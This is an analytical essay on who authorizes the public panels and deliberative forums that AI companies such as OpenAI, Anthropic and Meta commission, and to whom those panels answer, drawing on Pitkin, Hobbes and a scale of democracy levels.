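# Who authorizes the public panels that AI companies commission, and to whom do they answer?

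## What does it mean to authorize a representative and to hold one to account?

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read a series of prompts and ranked four possible chatbot answers to each. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave, and then decided in internal review what to change.

AI developers have put questions of this kind to panels, deliberative forums and polls. A "public input body" here means any panel, assembly, forum or polled sample that a company convenes to say how its AI systems should behave. Four parties matter to such a body. The commissioning company is the developer that asks for the input and decides what to do with it. The organizer is the university, non-profit or firm that runs the process for the company, though OpenAI's own researchers ran its process. The participants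 are the members of the public who deliberate, vote or answer. The constituency is everyone the participants supposedly speak for.

The last two are easy to confuse. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents further data from the same thousand or so people. It attributes the views to the people surveyed and disclaims any perfect picture of what everyone wants from AI. Yet OpenAI said it asked them because its systems should reflect the values of all the people it serves, so it hoped to learn something about a vastly larger group from their answers. Political theorists have long argued, in other settings, about whether and in what sense a small group like this represents a larger one.

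Public input bodies differ in how people join them and how much participants do. Selection by lot, or sortition, means choosing participants at random, often with adjustments so that the group matches the population. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot whose members learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a sample of people answer a survey before and after studying and discussing an issue. In an online opinion poll, many people answer the same questions over the internet without discussing them. OpenAI's exercise was closest to the online poll, although its participants also explained their rankings.

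Commentators disagree about whether the members of even the more deliberative panels represent anyone. Brown (2006), in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, looked at deliberative polls and three similar formats that bring lay people together for a few days to hear experts and discuss policy. One writer he quotes thought that panel members "can only represent themselves", while another thought that organizers select them to represent a microcosm of their community. Brown also noticed that many writers put scare quotes around "representation", or called panels representative "in some sense" without saying in what sense.

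### Pitkin's two formal views

Most discussions of representation now begin with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). For Pitkin, to represent is to make present again someone or something that is absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she sorted the uses of the word into four views. The descriptive view concerns how closely representatives resemble the people they represent, the symbolic view concerns what they mean to those people, and the substantive view concerns what they do in those people's interest. The fourth view covers authorization and accountability. Pitkin called it formalistic because it concerns the institutional arrangements around a representative, not the representative's character or conduct.

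The account of authorization used here comes from chapter 16 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, which borrows its terms from the stage and from property law. An actor speaks or acts in another's name, and the author owns those words and actions, much as an owner owns goods. Authority is the right to do an act, and the actor holds it by commission from the author. Any agreement the actor makes within that commission binds the author as if the author had made it in person. On this account, representation begins when the author grants authority, and whatever the actor later does under that grant counts as the author's own act.

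Hobbes held that an agreement the actor makes outside his commission does not bind the author, and that anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has "doth it at his own perill". If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds him alone, since he is its only author. Hobbes applied the same reasoning to a multitude, which becomes one person when a single man or an assembly represents it with the consent of every member. Each member owns everything the representative does if they gave their authority "without stint", but only what they commissioned if they set limits. Hobbes needed the unlimited grant for his theory of the sovereign.

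In a few of Hobbes's examples, the party being represented does not authorize the representative. A bridge or a hospital cannot authorize anyone, so an overseer who acts in its name gets authority from the people who own or govern it. A guardian acts for a child on authority from whoever has the right to govern the child. Hobbes thought both arrangements were impossible before there was a civil government. In an election, the people represented also grant the authority. Hobbes's examples show that these can be different parties, which matters for a panel that a company convenes.

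Scholars differ over how much of representation Hobbes meant authorization to explain. Pitkin treated it as Hobbes's definition of the whole concept. Orwin (1975), in *On the Sovereign Authorization*, pointed out that Hobbes used the idea only in *Leviathan* and presented it there as one kind of representation among others. But it was the only kind he used in his political doctrine, so the two readings differ little when applied to politics.

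On the accountability view, someone is a representative because they must answer afterwards to the people they acted for, by explaining themselves or by facing a penalty such as the loss of office. According to Brown, authorization usually comes before representation, and accountability comes after it. Pitkin wrote much less about accountability than about authorization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her dismissing the accountability view as "not an important strand in the literature of representation", and notes that she never examined the different meanings of accountability as carefully as she examined the other views.

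The early English Parliament combined authorization with accountability. Pitkin (2006), in *Representação*, the Portuguese translation of a 1989 essay, recounts that the king began to summon knights and burgesses for his own administrative and political convenience. At first, what mattered most was their authority to bind their communities to pay the taxes he wanted. The communities often limited that authority or attached instructions to it, and some members had to go back and consult before they could agree to an unusual tax. The communities paid these men and could ask them, on their return, to account for what they had done. Nobody yet called them representatives. Although the king summoned them and wanted a particular answer, they got their authority from their communities and answered to them.

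### Pitkin's objection

Pitkin thought both views left out most of what people mean by representing. Pitkin (1964) called Hobbes's definition peculiar and one-sided because the representative freely exercises a right while the represented must bear responsibility for the result. In the later essay, Pitkin concluded that authorization gives the representative new rights and powers but gives the represented only new obligations, so on Hobbes's explicit definition nobody can represent people badly. Everything a representative does within the grant of authority counts as equally good representation.

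On Pitkin's reading, Hobbes also gained an unearned advantage from the word "representative." English speakers of his time already expected certain conduct from anyone they called a representative, so by using the word for the sovereign, Hobbes encouraged his readers to expect the sovereign to look after his subjects. His formal definition then prevented subjects from appealing to that expectation to criticize or resist the sovereign. Something similar could happen with any body described as "public" or "representative" if its organizers have satisfied only a formal condition and its audience takes the description as a promise about conduct.

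The accountability view does place a duty on the representative, but only a duty to answer at the end. Suppose a councillor ignores her constituents for four years, stands for re-election, loses and leaves quietly. She has done everything that the accountability view requires of her. The voters may have had excellent reasons for removing her, but those reasons came from some other idea of what a councillor ought to do. The two halves of the formalistic view, authorization and accountability, describe how representation begins and ends, but not what the representative does in between. Pitkin complained, in a line that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that formalistic theorists allowed "no limits on, or standards for, the conduct of a representative".

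Formal arrangements can still affect conduct. Brown accepts that we learn nothing about the activity of representing from authorization alone, but he adds that authorizing people usually coincides with selecting them, and that the method of selection strongly influences the kind of representation that follows. Elections also affect conduct as a form of accountability, he argues, because officials who expect to face the voters have an incentive to act in ways the voters will like, well before the vote. Pitkin's objection therefore holds against the formal views as definitions of representing, or of representing well, but it leaves open how far a sensible arrangement makes good conduct more likely.

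### What the formal tests can still establish

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Pitkin, one can use the authorization view to assess whether a representative legitimately holds the position, and the accountability view to determine whether the represented can sanction the representative or whether the representative has been responsive to them. Neither view gives a standard for how well the representative behaves. A panel might give a company excellent advice that nobody had authorized it to give on the public's behalf, and a properly elected legislature might pass a foolish law. It helps to keep these judgments separate, because people can be tempted to decide whether a panel has a mandate by whether they like its recommendations. The formal tests are also fairly easy to apply, since an election result, a statute, a contract or a company's published terms will often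 settle the matter.

Representatives can also be authorized without an election. Brown counts appointment by elected officials as a form of public authorization, as well as licensing by a professional body according to published criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that formal procedures are no longer enough to describe political representation, because non-governmental organizations, corporations and others now speak and act for people who never voted for them. Someone with neither a grant of authority nor a duty to answer may still represent others, but only in one of Pitkin's remaining senses, for example by resembling them closely or by arguing well for their interests.

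Together, the two views give us four questions to ask any supposed representative: who granted the authority, what does it cover, who may demand an account, and what happens if the account is bad?

In Hobbes's scheme, a representative's authority comes from an author, who grants a commission of some extent. A right to give advice is different from a right to decide, and an act outside the commission binds only the person who performs it. The accountability view concerns who receives the representative's account and what happens if it is bad. Even conscientious answering is of little use to the constituency unless it is to one of its members or someone who acts for it. And if a bad account has no consequences, the people who receive it can do nothing about it.

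### A councillor, a juror and a consultant

Most people's intuitions about representation fit the case of an elected councillor. Her authority comes most obviously from the voters of her ward, who gave her the seat, but in most countries a statute sets what the council may do, and a court can strike down a decision that goes beyond it. Any resident may demand an account from her, including those who voted for her opponent and those who did not vote. If the account is bad, the voters can remove her at the next election, but in many places they can do very little before then. If she has already decided to retire, losing the election is no longer a threat. Her accountability therefore varies with the electoral calendar, although her authorization stays clear throughout her term.

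The trial juror is a more unusual case, but in some ways closer to a panel chosen by lot. No one elects jurors; the law authorizes them, through a court that picks them partly at random, to decide a case but not to speak for anyone. They have a great deal of power over a very small area. Brown notes that juries in the United States make legally binding decisions, but only on matters of fact or at most of law, and cannot make new laws. Jurors bring a range of social perspectives, but Brown adds that they do not act on behalf of other people, except in the broad sense of promoting the interests of society as a whole.

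Jurors are only weakly accountable. In common-law countries, they ordinarily give no reasons for a verdict. A juror who takes a bribe can go to prison, but one who merely judges badly faces no penalty. The usual remedy is for a higher court to review the verdict and the trial and overturn a conviction, without calling jurors back to explain themselves. Most people accept this because the law defines jurors' task so narrowly and because other institutions can correct some of their mistakes. It would be much harder to accept from someone who wrote general rules and answered to nobody for them.

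Suppose a company hires a consultant to find out what its customers want. The company gives her authority, and the contract defines her task. Her advice binds nobody unless the contract also lets her sign agreements in the company's name. The company may question her work, and if her answers are poor, it can end the contract or decline to hire her again. She passes both formal tests when judged as the company's agent.

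Her report, though, may be full of sentences about what the customers want, and a reader could easily take her for their spokeswoman. All four answers change if she is supposed to represent the customers rather than the company. The customers gave her no authority, set no limits on what she might say about them, have no right to see the report, and cannot dismiss her if she gets them wrong. Her description of them could still be accurate, and the company might act on it to their benefit.

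A public input body requires the same care. Its participants may have a clear commission from the company that recruited them but none from the constituency. Who authorizes the company and to whom it answers are separate questions, because the company has the final say on whether to adopt, change or reject what the participants recommend.

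## Who decides each step when an AI company asks the public?

Before a public input body can advise a company, someone must choose the question, define the population, recruit the participants and prepare their reading material. Afterwards, someone must interpret the answers and decide whether to act on them. The company can make each of these six decisions itself, hand it to an organizer or share it with the participants. In Hobbes's terms, the decisions others make beforehand limit the participants' commission.

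*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. For its 2023 project, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into technology. They asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on rules for a chatbot and to add their own. They called the exercise Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution.

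Meta's public panels, which it calls Community Forums, drew on citizens' assemblies and began with a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries. In October 2023, a forum of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide how generative AI interacts with users. In October 2024, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for users. All the forums on AI were deliberative polls, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped Meta design and run them.

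Two more forums took place in November 2025. In the Industry-Wide Forum, 503 people in India and the United States gave their views on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies involved as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta also held its own forum with Stanford on AI wearables, mainly glasses with a built-in assistant that can record what the wearer sees. All 319 participants were from the United States, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results the following June.

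The table shows who made each decision in these processes and in OpenAI's collective alignment exercise. "Unclear" means neither the organizer nor the companies have identified the decision-maker in their accounts of the forum.

| Process | Question and options | Population | Recruitment | Briefing | Interpretation | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project; participants added rules | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project: US adults | A survey company | Short instructions only | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic |
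| Meta forum on chatbots, October 2023 | Meta, Stanford and the Behavioral Insights Team | Meta: four countries | YouGov | An advisory committee vetted it | Stanford, then Meta | Meta |
| Meta forum on agents, October 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | Five countries, probably Meta's choice | Stanford and polling firms | Meta, Stanford and outside experts | Stanford, then Meta | Meta |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, August 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI: English readers in 19 countries | OpenAI | None described | OpenAI's researchers and models | OpenAI |
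| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Stanford and the companies; the split is unclear | India and the United States; unclear who chose | Unclear | Non-profits and academics vetted it | Stanford, then each company | Each company |
| Meta forum on wearables, November 2025 | Meta, with Stanford | United States, probably Meta's choice | Probably Stanford and polling firms | An advisory committee vetted it | Stanford, then Meta | Meta |

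A company kept the final say in all six processes. Control over the earlier decisions varied more, and some of those decisions greatly affected what participants could tell the company.

### Choosing the question and the possible answers

Under Meta's published criteria, a topic must be significant, difficult and broad. Meta considers a topic broad if the possible solutions affect a whole category of governance rather than a single product. Requiring breadth makes sense for a short discussion among people who are new to the subject, but it also makes it unlikely that Meta will ever ask a forum whether to launch a particular product.

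Someone then has to turn the topic into proposals that people can rate. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how this worked in October 2023. Stanford directed the design in collaboration with Meta and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. The agenda, set before participants arrived, had 38 proposals on matters such as whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations and whether it should seem as human as possible. Participants received background material and arguments for and against the proposals. Over a weekend, they discussed the proposals in small groups and agreed on questions for panels of experts, which gave them some control over what they learned.

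The forum on wearables shows how much depends on that list. Participants considered three proposals for how AI glasses should record. The glasses could constantly process their surroundings and choose automatically when to record, ask the wearer for permission first, or record only when the wearer told them to. After deliberation, 85.5 percent supported leaving control with the wearer. But under all three proposals, people would wear the glasses. Participants could oppose every proposal and raise the privacy of bystanders in discussion, but none of the proposals in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report would have banned the glasses in any setting. The 85.5 percent is therefore good evidence of which design people preferred, but weak evidence of whether they wanted the glasses around them.

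Anthropic's participants had more influence at this stage. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project wrote the opening set of rules, but participants who thought something important was missing could write a new rule for the others to vote on. The two organizations still screened these additions.

### Defining the population and filling the seats

Meta chose the four countries for 2023, which Chang and colleagues describe as having a large number of Meta users. But the samples came from the general adult population, including people who had never used a chatbot. Meta says that the forums let it learn from the people who use its platforms, and that its products should represent those people. So the constituency might be Meta's users or the adults of the four countries, and the two groups only partly overlap. A Meta user in Kenya or Japan, for example, could not be selected. Stanford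 also recruited each national sample separately and asks readers to treat the forum as four independent deliberations, so the 1,545 participants should not be counted as a single assembly.

The polling company YouGov recruited participants from its online panels, which people choose to join. It interviewed 16,344 panel members in the four countries, of whom 5,476 expressed interest in taking part. Of these, 3,974 were invited and 1,502 went into a control group that answered the surveys without deliberating. Of those invited, 1,545 (38.9 percent) took part. That was nearly double the 200 per country that the organizers had planned for, but fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov had interviewed.

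YouGov decided whom to ask, and those people then largely decided for themselves whether to take part. YouGov weighted the results so that the sample matched each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues therefore call the results generalizable to the whole population. That seems too strong, because the weights cannot correct for people's willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group does not solve this problem, because its members had also expressed interest. Comparing the two groups can show what deliberation changed, but not how interested people differ from everyone else.

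### Briefing and moderating the participants

Most participants know little about the subject when they start, so whoever writes the briefing has a good deal of influence. Meta develops its educational material with Stanford and other outside experts. An advisory committee vetted the briefings for the 2023 forum and supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions. Outside vetting is a safeguard against a slanted briefing, but it is less useful against omissions if the people who approved the text also sit on the expert panels where participants might discover what was left out.

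The Industry-Wide Forum had a similar arrangement, with named reviewers. The Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights) and academics from two Indian institutions checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also served as expert panelists. The Collective Intelligence Project was already advising the group of companies. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced the organization's role as a partnership with the forum. It had also run Anthropic's exercise two years earlier. That experience probably made it better at checking a briefing than most organizations, but it was reviewing material for a project in which it was a partner.

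By the time of the wearables forum, a chatbot was helping to inform participants. They could ask it questions before the event, and 56.5 percent of them did. Stanford had loaded it with only the briefing materials, and it refused questions that were not relevant to them, so participants could not use it to find out what the briefing might have left out.

Software also chaired the small groups. Stanford's online platform managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk, stepped in when people were uncivil and moved each group on to the next proposal. More than 90 percent of participants agreed that it gave everyone an opportunity to take part, but 20 percent also agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. That second figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since people might say the same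 of a human chair. Some participants may also have had the briefing or the list of proposals in mind. Still, 20 percent is a lot for a moderator that is supposed to be neutral.

The knowledge tests suggest that participants did depend on what the organizers gave them. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51.2 percent before the event to 78.7 percent after it. But the share who correctly answered what kind of data large language models use rose only from 12 to 13.4 percent. Stanford concluded that deliberation had clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works. Participants with such limited understanding can say what they value, but they would struggle to notice if a briefing misdescribed the technology.

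### OpenAI's exercise from prompt to rule

OpenAI ran its collective alignment exercise itself and names no outside recruiter. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the group originally came from more than 50 countries. Participants could write their explanations in their native language but had to be able to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges biased the selection.

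OpenAI asked participants to judge answers to prompts rather than read the Model Spec, which is a long document. The researchers selected the prompts in advance, on subjects where the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they generated three answers meant to cover a realistic range of views on how to respond, and added a fourth from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models at the time. Each participant worked through between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, the participant ranked the answers, gave reasons, scored a set of criteria the researchers had written, and then wrote further criteria.

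In the explanations and extra criteria, participants could raise points that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. The ranking only let them put the four answers in order, even if they disliked all of them. OpenAI lists the choice of prompts as a limitation of the study because it shaped the feedback. It also notes that people judged each difference in isolation. For instance, someone could favor more permissive answers to requests for erotica without having to consider children's safety.

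To compare rankings of particular answers with the general rules in its Model Spec, OpenAI then built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that received the Spec and put the same four answers in the order the rules seemed to require. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

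The 80 percent figure compares people's rankings with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. It doesn't measure public approval of the Spec, since no participant approved or rejected any part of it. OpenAI says that many of the rules are open to different readings and that the result may depend on which model does the ranking. It also says that the model it used had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. So some of the agreement may reflect what the model had learned about people's tastes in chatbot answers and have little to do with the Spec. One way to test this would be to have the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec and check how far the agreement falls.

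The researchers then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, drafted changes to the Spec and tested them on the ranker. It kept the drafts that brought the ranker's order closer to the participants'. OpenAI ran one version on large batches of conversations and another on single conversations, and both produced much the same proposals.

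In the other method, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. The researcher sometimes noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want attention paid to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI doubts that a person could keep reading this way as the number of participants grows. With either method, a model helped decide what the participants had meant.

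OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications of what the existing principles already implied and changes to the principles themselves. It said it would be less likely to adopt changes higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, especially at the platform level, where OpenAI sets its own rules. Participants therefore had the least influence over the rules with the most authority. Some of those rules guard against serious harm, which is a good reason not to rewrite them based on a survey. But OpenAI also decided where to limit participants' influence, and participants had no say in that decision.

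In the last step, internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits, such as whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. They also considered risks that could not show up in the data, such as mass manipulation on the platform. During the review, the research team kept revising the proposals by hand. OpenAI adopted some of them, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of internal stakeholders, from departments including research, safety, legal and communications, approves the final text. The public can send feedback, but nobody outside the company takes part in the approval.

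OpenAI never showed the final proposals to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they intended. The company knew how to ask them. In an earlier announcement of a new version of the Spec, it had described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behavior. The participants could have said better than anyone else whether the researchers and models had understood them, and asking them would not have given them a veto. OpenAI did publish the data, so outsiders can at least draft rival proposals from the same rankings and compare the results.

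### What happens to the answers from the forums

After a Meta forum, Meta receives the survey results and the main themes of the small-group discussions. Stanford publishes the final report, which makes it harder for Meta to misdescribe what people said. Stanford has also published results that a client might not like. Meta sells AI glasses, and the wearables report includes four statements that such glasses would improve people's ability to do things in daily life or at work. None of the four reached 40 percent agreement, even after deliberation.

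The same report shows that the organizer decides what readers see. Participants in that forum discussed sharing their data as well as what glasses should record. The report has tables of opinion before and after deliberation for the proposals on glasses, but none for data sharing. Two questions on data sharing appear only in a comparison of urban, suburban and rural participants. Stanford may well have kept this material for a separate publication, but participants who wanted the public to see their views on data sharing had to wait for someone else to release them.

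It is unclear who was in charge of the Industry-Wide Forum. Stanford says that it convened the companies and led the project. Meta writes in its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* that "we conducted" the forum, in partnership with Stanford, and lists it among its own Community Forums. These descriptions could both be accurate if several parties shared the work, but anyone who wanted to complain about the choice of question would need to know which party chose it.

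The companies then interpreted the results for themselves. Participants had favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, though less so if the user had to approve the final action. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said these views underscored the importance of Cohere's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. She may be right, but a company can easily find support for its current plans in such a general result. In the published accounts, no company commits to adopting any particular finding. Meta says of its own forums that it works with teams across the company to inform decisions, and that this can take time and affect several products.

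### Who pays, and on what terms

The companies and organizers say little about money. Meta writes that it invests in its forums. Chang and colleagues mention that YouGov worked on commission, and the wearables report contains no funding statement. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*, a DoorDash director said that the company was proud to "support and participate in" the Industry-Wide Forum, but the announcement does not specify whether that support included money. OpenAI presumably paid for its own exercise, but its account gives no budget.

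No contract between a company and an organizer seems to be public for any of these processes. Such a contract could show whether Meta could have removed a proposal from the agenda, and whether Stanford may publish a result that Meta dislikes without asking first. The public safeguards are matters of practice. Outside experts vet the briefings, a control group answers the same surveys, and Stanford releases the results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in advance, in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, to publish the findings of that forum and hold webinars about them. The lab seems to have followed these good practices for years, but without published terms, outsiders can't tell whether a company would be free to drop them.

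Stanford also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Its lab worked on Meta's forums every year from 2022 to 2025, and the events run on a platform it helped create. It told companies that the Industry-Wide Forum would improve "product market fit" (how well products match what people want to use) and build trust and legitimacy with users. A university can hold these aims and still run an honest poll, and the results on AI glasses suggest that Stanford did. But these aims mostly benefit the companies, and a participant might have expected more emphasis on the public's interests.

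### Processes since early 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have announced a second round of collective alignment by early October 2026. In March it said it was investing in public feedback mechanisms of this kind, but it gave no date or design for the next round.

Stanford has announced another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said more companies would join and the discussion would cover a wider range of subjects. In August 2026, the lab's list of forums still included only the 2025 event.

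The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab scheduled an invitation-only symposium for industry leaders and experts in July 2026. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* sets out the themes, which include trust in AI, public knowledge of it and obstacles to adopting it. The organizers describe the symposium as a continuation of their work with the public and industry on AI agents, and they expect that work to produce guidelines and industry-wide recommendations. They invited companies, researchers, policymakers and practitioners to submit papers. The call for papers does not mention the people who had deliberated in the forums.

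## Does a body that only advises need a mandate?

A company that keeps the final say can argue that nobody had to elect its panel, because a panel that only gives advice needs no mandate (authorization from the people it supposedly speaks for). The strength of that argument depends partly on how much power the panel has.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale of six Democracy Levels, which describe how much of a decision a company, or any other authority that could decide alone, has handed over to a democratic process. The idea comes partly from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the software. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may be used to persuade people.

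| Level | What the democratic process does | How the rules on persuasion come about |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, when the company wants it to and on a question the company chose | The process produces recommendations, which the company interprets and turns into rules |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that the company must carry out by default | The process produces the rules themselves, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
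| L3 | Makes binding decisions | The rules take effect unless a procedure fixed beforehand finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically, under conditions the company has committed itself to | A binding process begins when, for example, the company is about to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Decides when and how such processes take place | Democratic bodies that check one another control both the rules and the procedure for changing them |

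A company at L1 can interpret the advice as it likes, so the advice can be a survey result or a list of themes. At L2 the participants have to produce something the company could put into effect as written.

A company can also be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content moderation, is at L4 when it rules on individual posts but at L1 when it gives opinions on policy. The levels measure only the transfer of power. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately, for instance by how informed and representative its participants are. The Oversight Board has more power than any Community Forum, although Meta did not design it to be democratically representative.

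Ovadya and colleagues put the Community Forums at L1 because the forums only inform Meta's decisions. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, which makes the low rating more convincing. The paper also puts Collective Constitutional AI at L1, a little more tentatively. Anthropic removed duplicates from the participants' principles, altered them slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles to train a deployed model.

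If Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing, accepting and rejecting the principles, the exercise could have reached L2. A binding commitment to adopt the results could have raised it to L3. Neither change would have required different participants or a different way of voting. By the same criteria, OpenAI's collective alignment exercise belongs at L1, since OpenAI chose the prompts and decided what the rankings meant.

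### The argument from lack of power

A defender of these panels can argue that people need authorization from others, and must answer to them, only if they have power over them. On this view, because an advisory body has no power over anyone, its members need no permission from the public and have no duty to answer to it.

The view that a purely advisory body needs no mandate has some merit. Ovadya and colleagues compare a process at L1 to a representative survey, and nobody asks survey respondents for their mandate. People defend citizens' assemblies in a similar way. In *Citizens' assemblies*, from Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, a speaker describes an assembly as "merely an advisory body", like a commission of experts that helps members of parliament with difficult decisions. The group also accepts that an assembly with greater binding force would need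 democratic legitimation.

A well-known definition of power also helps the defender. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) write that one party has power over another if the two disagree and the second complies because it fears losing something it values more than getting its way. Influence changes what someone does without any such threat. The participants in a forum have nothing to threaten Meta with, so at most they influence it.

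Bachrach and Baratz admit that power and influence are hard to tell apart in practice. Their example is a young man who obeys his rich uncle, perhaps because he admires wealthy men or because he wants the inheritance. A company that follows a published panel result may likewise respect the participants or fear bad headlines. If it fears the headlines, the threat comes from journalists and customers, so the participants still have no power of their own.

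### What advice can do to people outside the panel

The advice can still affect many people who took no part in giving it. OpenAI says it wants public input because "the defaults of a model are powerful". A default is what a model does when the user or developer has not specified a preference. According to OpenAI's account of the Model Spec, users can change some defaults, such as tone, without an explicit instruction, but they must ask explicitly to override others, such as objectivity. They cannot override the hard rules.

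Suppose participants prefer cautious answers on some subject and the company trains its next model to give them. Everyone who does not ask for something else then gets cautious answers, and many of them probably never learn that they could have asked.

It is less clear how often advice gets that far. Meta says its forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse played a direct role in its decision to offer creators on its Horizon platform "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta's statement is the only evidence for this, but together with Anthropic's one clause and the changes that OpenAI adopted, it suggests that advice sometimes reaches products.

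The defender can reply that a newspaper columnist might also persuade a company to change a default, and nobody thinks the columnist needs a mandate. The company made the change, so it should answer for it. This seems mostly right about the participants, but it relies on a narrow meaning of "power" that requires a threat. By that definition, the company has hardly any power over its users either, since nobody threatens a person who receives a cautious answer. Yet few people would conclude that the company doesn't have to answer to its users for its rules.

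So the argument is hard to make with a single meaning of "power". If the word covers only threats, an advisory panel clearly has no power, but it is no longer plausible that only power requires authorization and accountability. If the word also covers settling what happens to other people, the demand for authorization makes sense again, but then a panel can have power without threatening anyone. How much power it has depends on how closely the company follows its advice. If the company always followed it, the panel would be making the decisions in practice, even if every document described it as advisory.

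A panel can also lend legitimacy to a company's decisions, which a columnist can't. OpenAI writes that a key goal of its exercise is to increase the legitimacy of the way it shapes model behavior. The questionnaire that Ovadya and colleagues offer to organizations choosing a level asks, among many other things, whether there is an opportunity for "decreased criticism or consequences" because of the legitimacy of the process. A company can fairly accept that benefit if the process has earned it. But if a user complains about a rule, the company may reply that the public chose it. The user can't question the participants, who could truthfully answer that they only gave advice and the company decided.

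OpenAI's announcement comes fairly close to such a claim. It says that the people surveyed largely agree with the Model Spec, although they never reviewed the document. To its credit, OpenAI also concedes that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

Bachrach and Baratz think that a command has authority for someone who regards it as reasonable by their own values, or who at least assumes that good reasons could be given. If a policeman asks to come in, most householders let him in on that assumption. If he turns out to have no good reason, Bachrach and Baratz call his authority "false" and attribute any further obedience to his power. A company's claim that "the public chose this" can work in the same way. People may accept a rule because they assume that the company could show who chose it and what it had asked them. If the participants in fact discussed a different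 question, the authority is false in this sense, even if the rule is a good one.

### Speaking in other people's name

Speaking for others also probably requires their permission, even when the speaker has no power over them. A tenant might, for example, write to her landlord on behalf of everyone in the building, saying they are happy to wait until spring for the elevator repair. She has no power over her neighbors, and the landlord may throw the letter away. Neighbors who never agreed to it still have a complaint, because she claimed a permission they had not given her and may have made it harder for them to convince the landlord that they want the repair this week. Under Hobbes's rule, an agreement made on pretended authority binds only the pretender, so the neighbors would not have to honor her offer, but the landlord could still believe her.

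Each participant in a panel answers only for herself. A report of the participants' answers can be a statement about the public, which needs evidence rather than permission. *CoVal* was careful to attribute the views to the people surveyed. But other people can turn such answers into a statement on the public's behalf. Meta, for example, writes that through the survey results and discussion themes "the public is able to provide more direct input" into its questions about innovation. If Meta means that it heard from a good sample, one can check the recruitment. But if it means that the public has now had its say, Meta was responsible for making sure that someone asked the public's permission.

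Participants at L1 therefore seem to need no mandate, as long as nobody presents their advice as the public's decision. This reasoning does not excuse the company that writes the rules, because it does more than advise. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that even the most thoughtful corporate document lacks the legitimacy that "only democratic authorization provides", and that publishing it makes it transparent but not legitimate. Abiri wants the public to take part directly in drafting the constitutions that govern how developers train AI.

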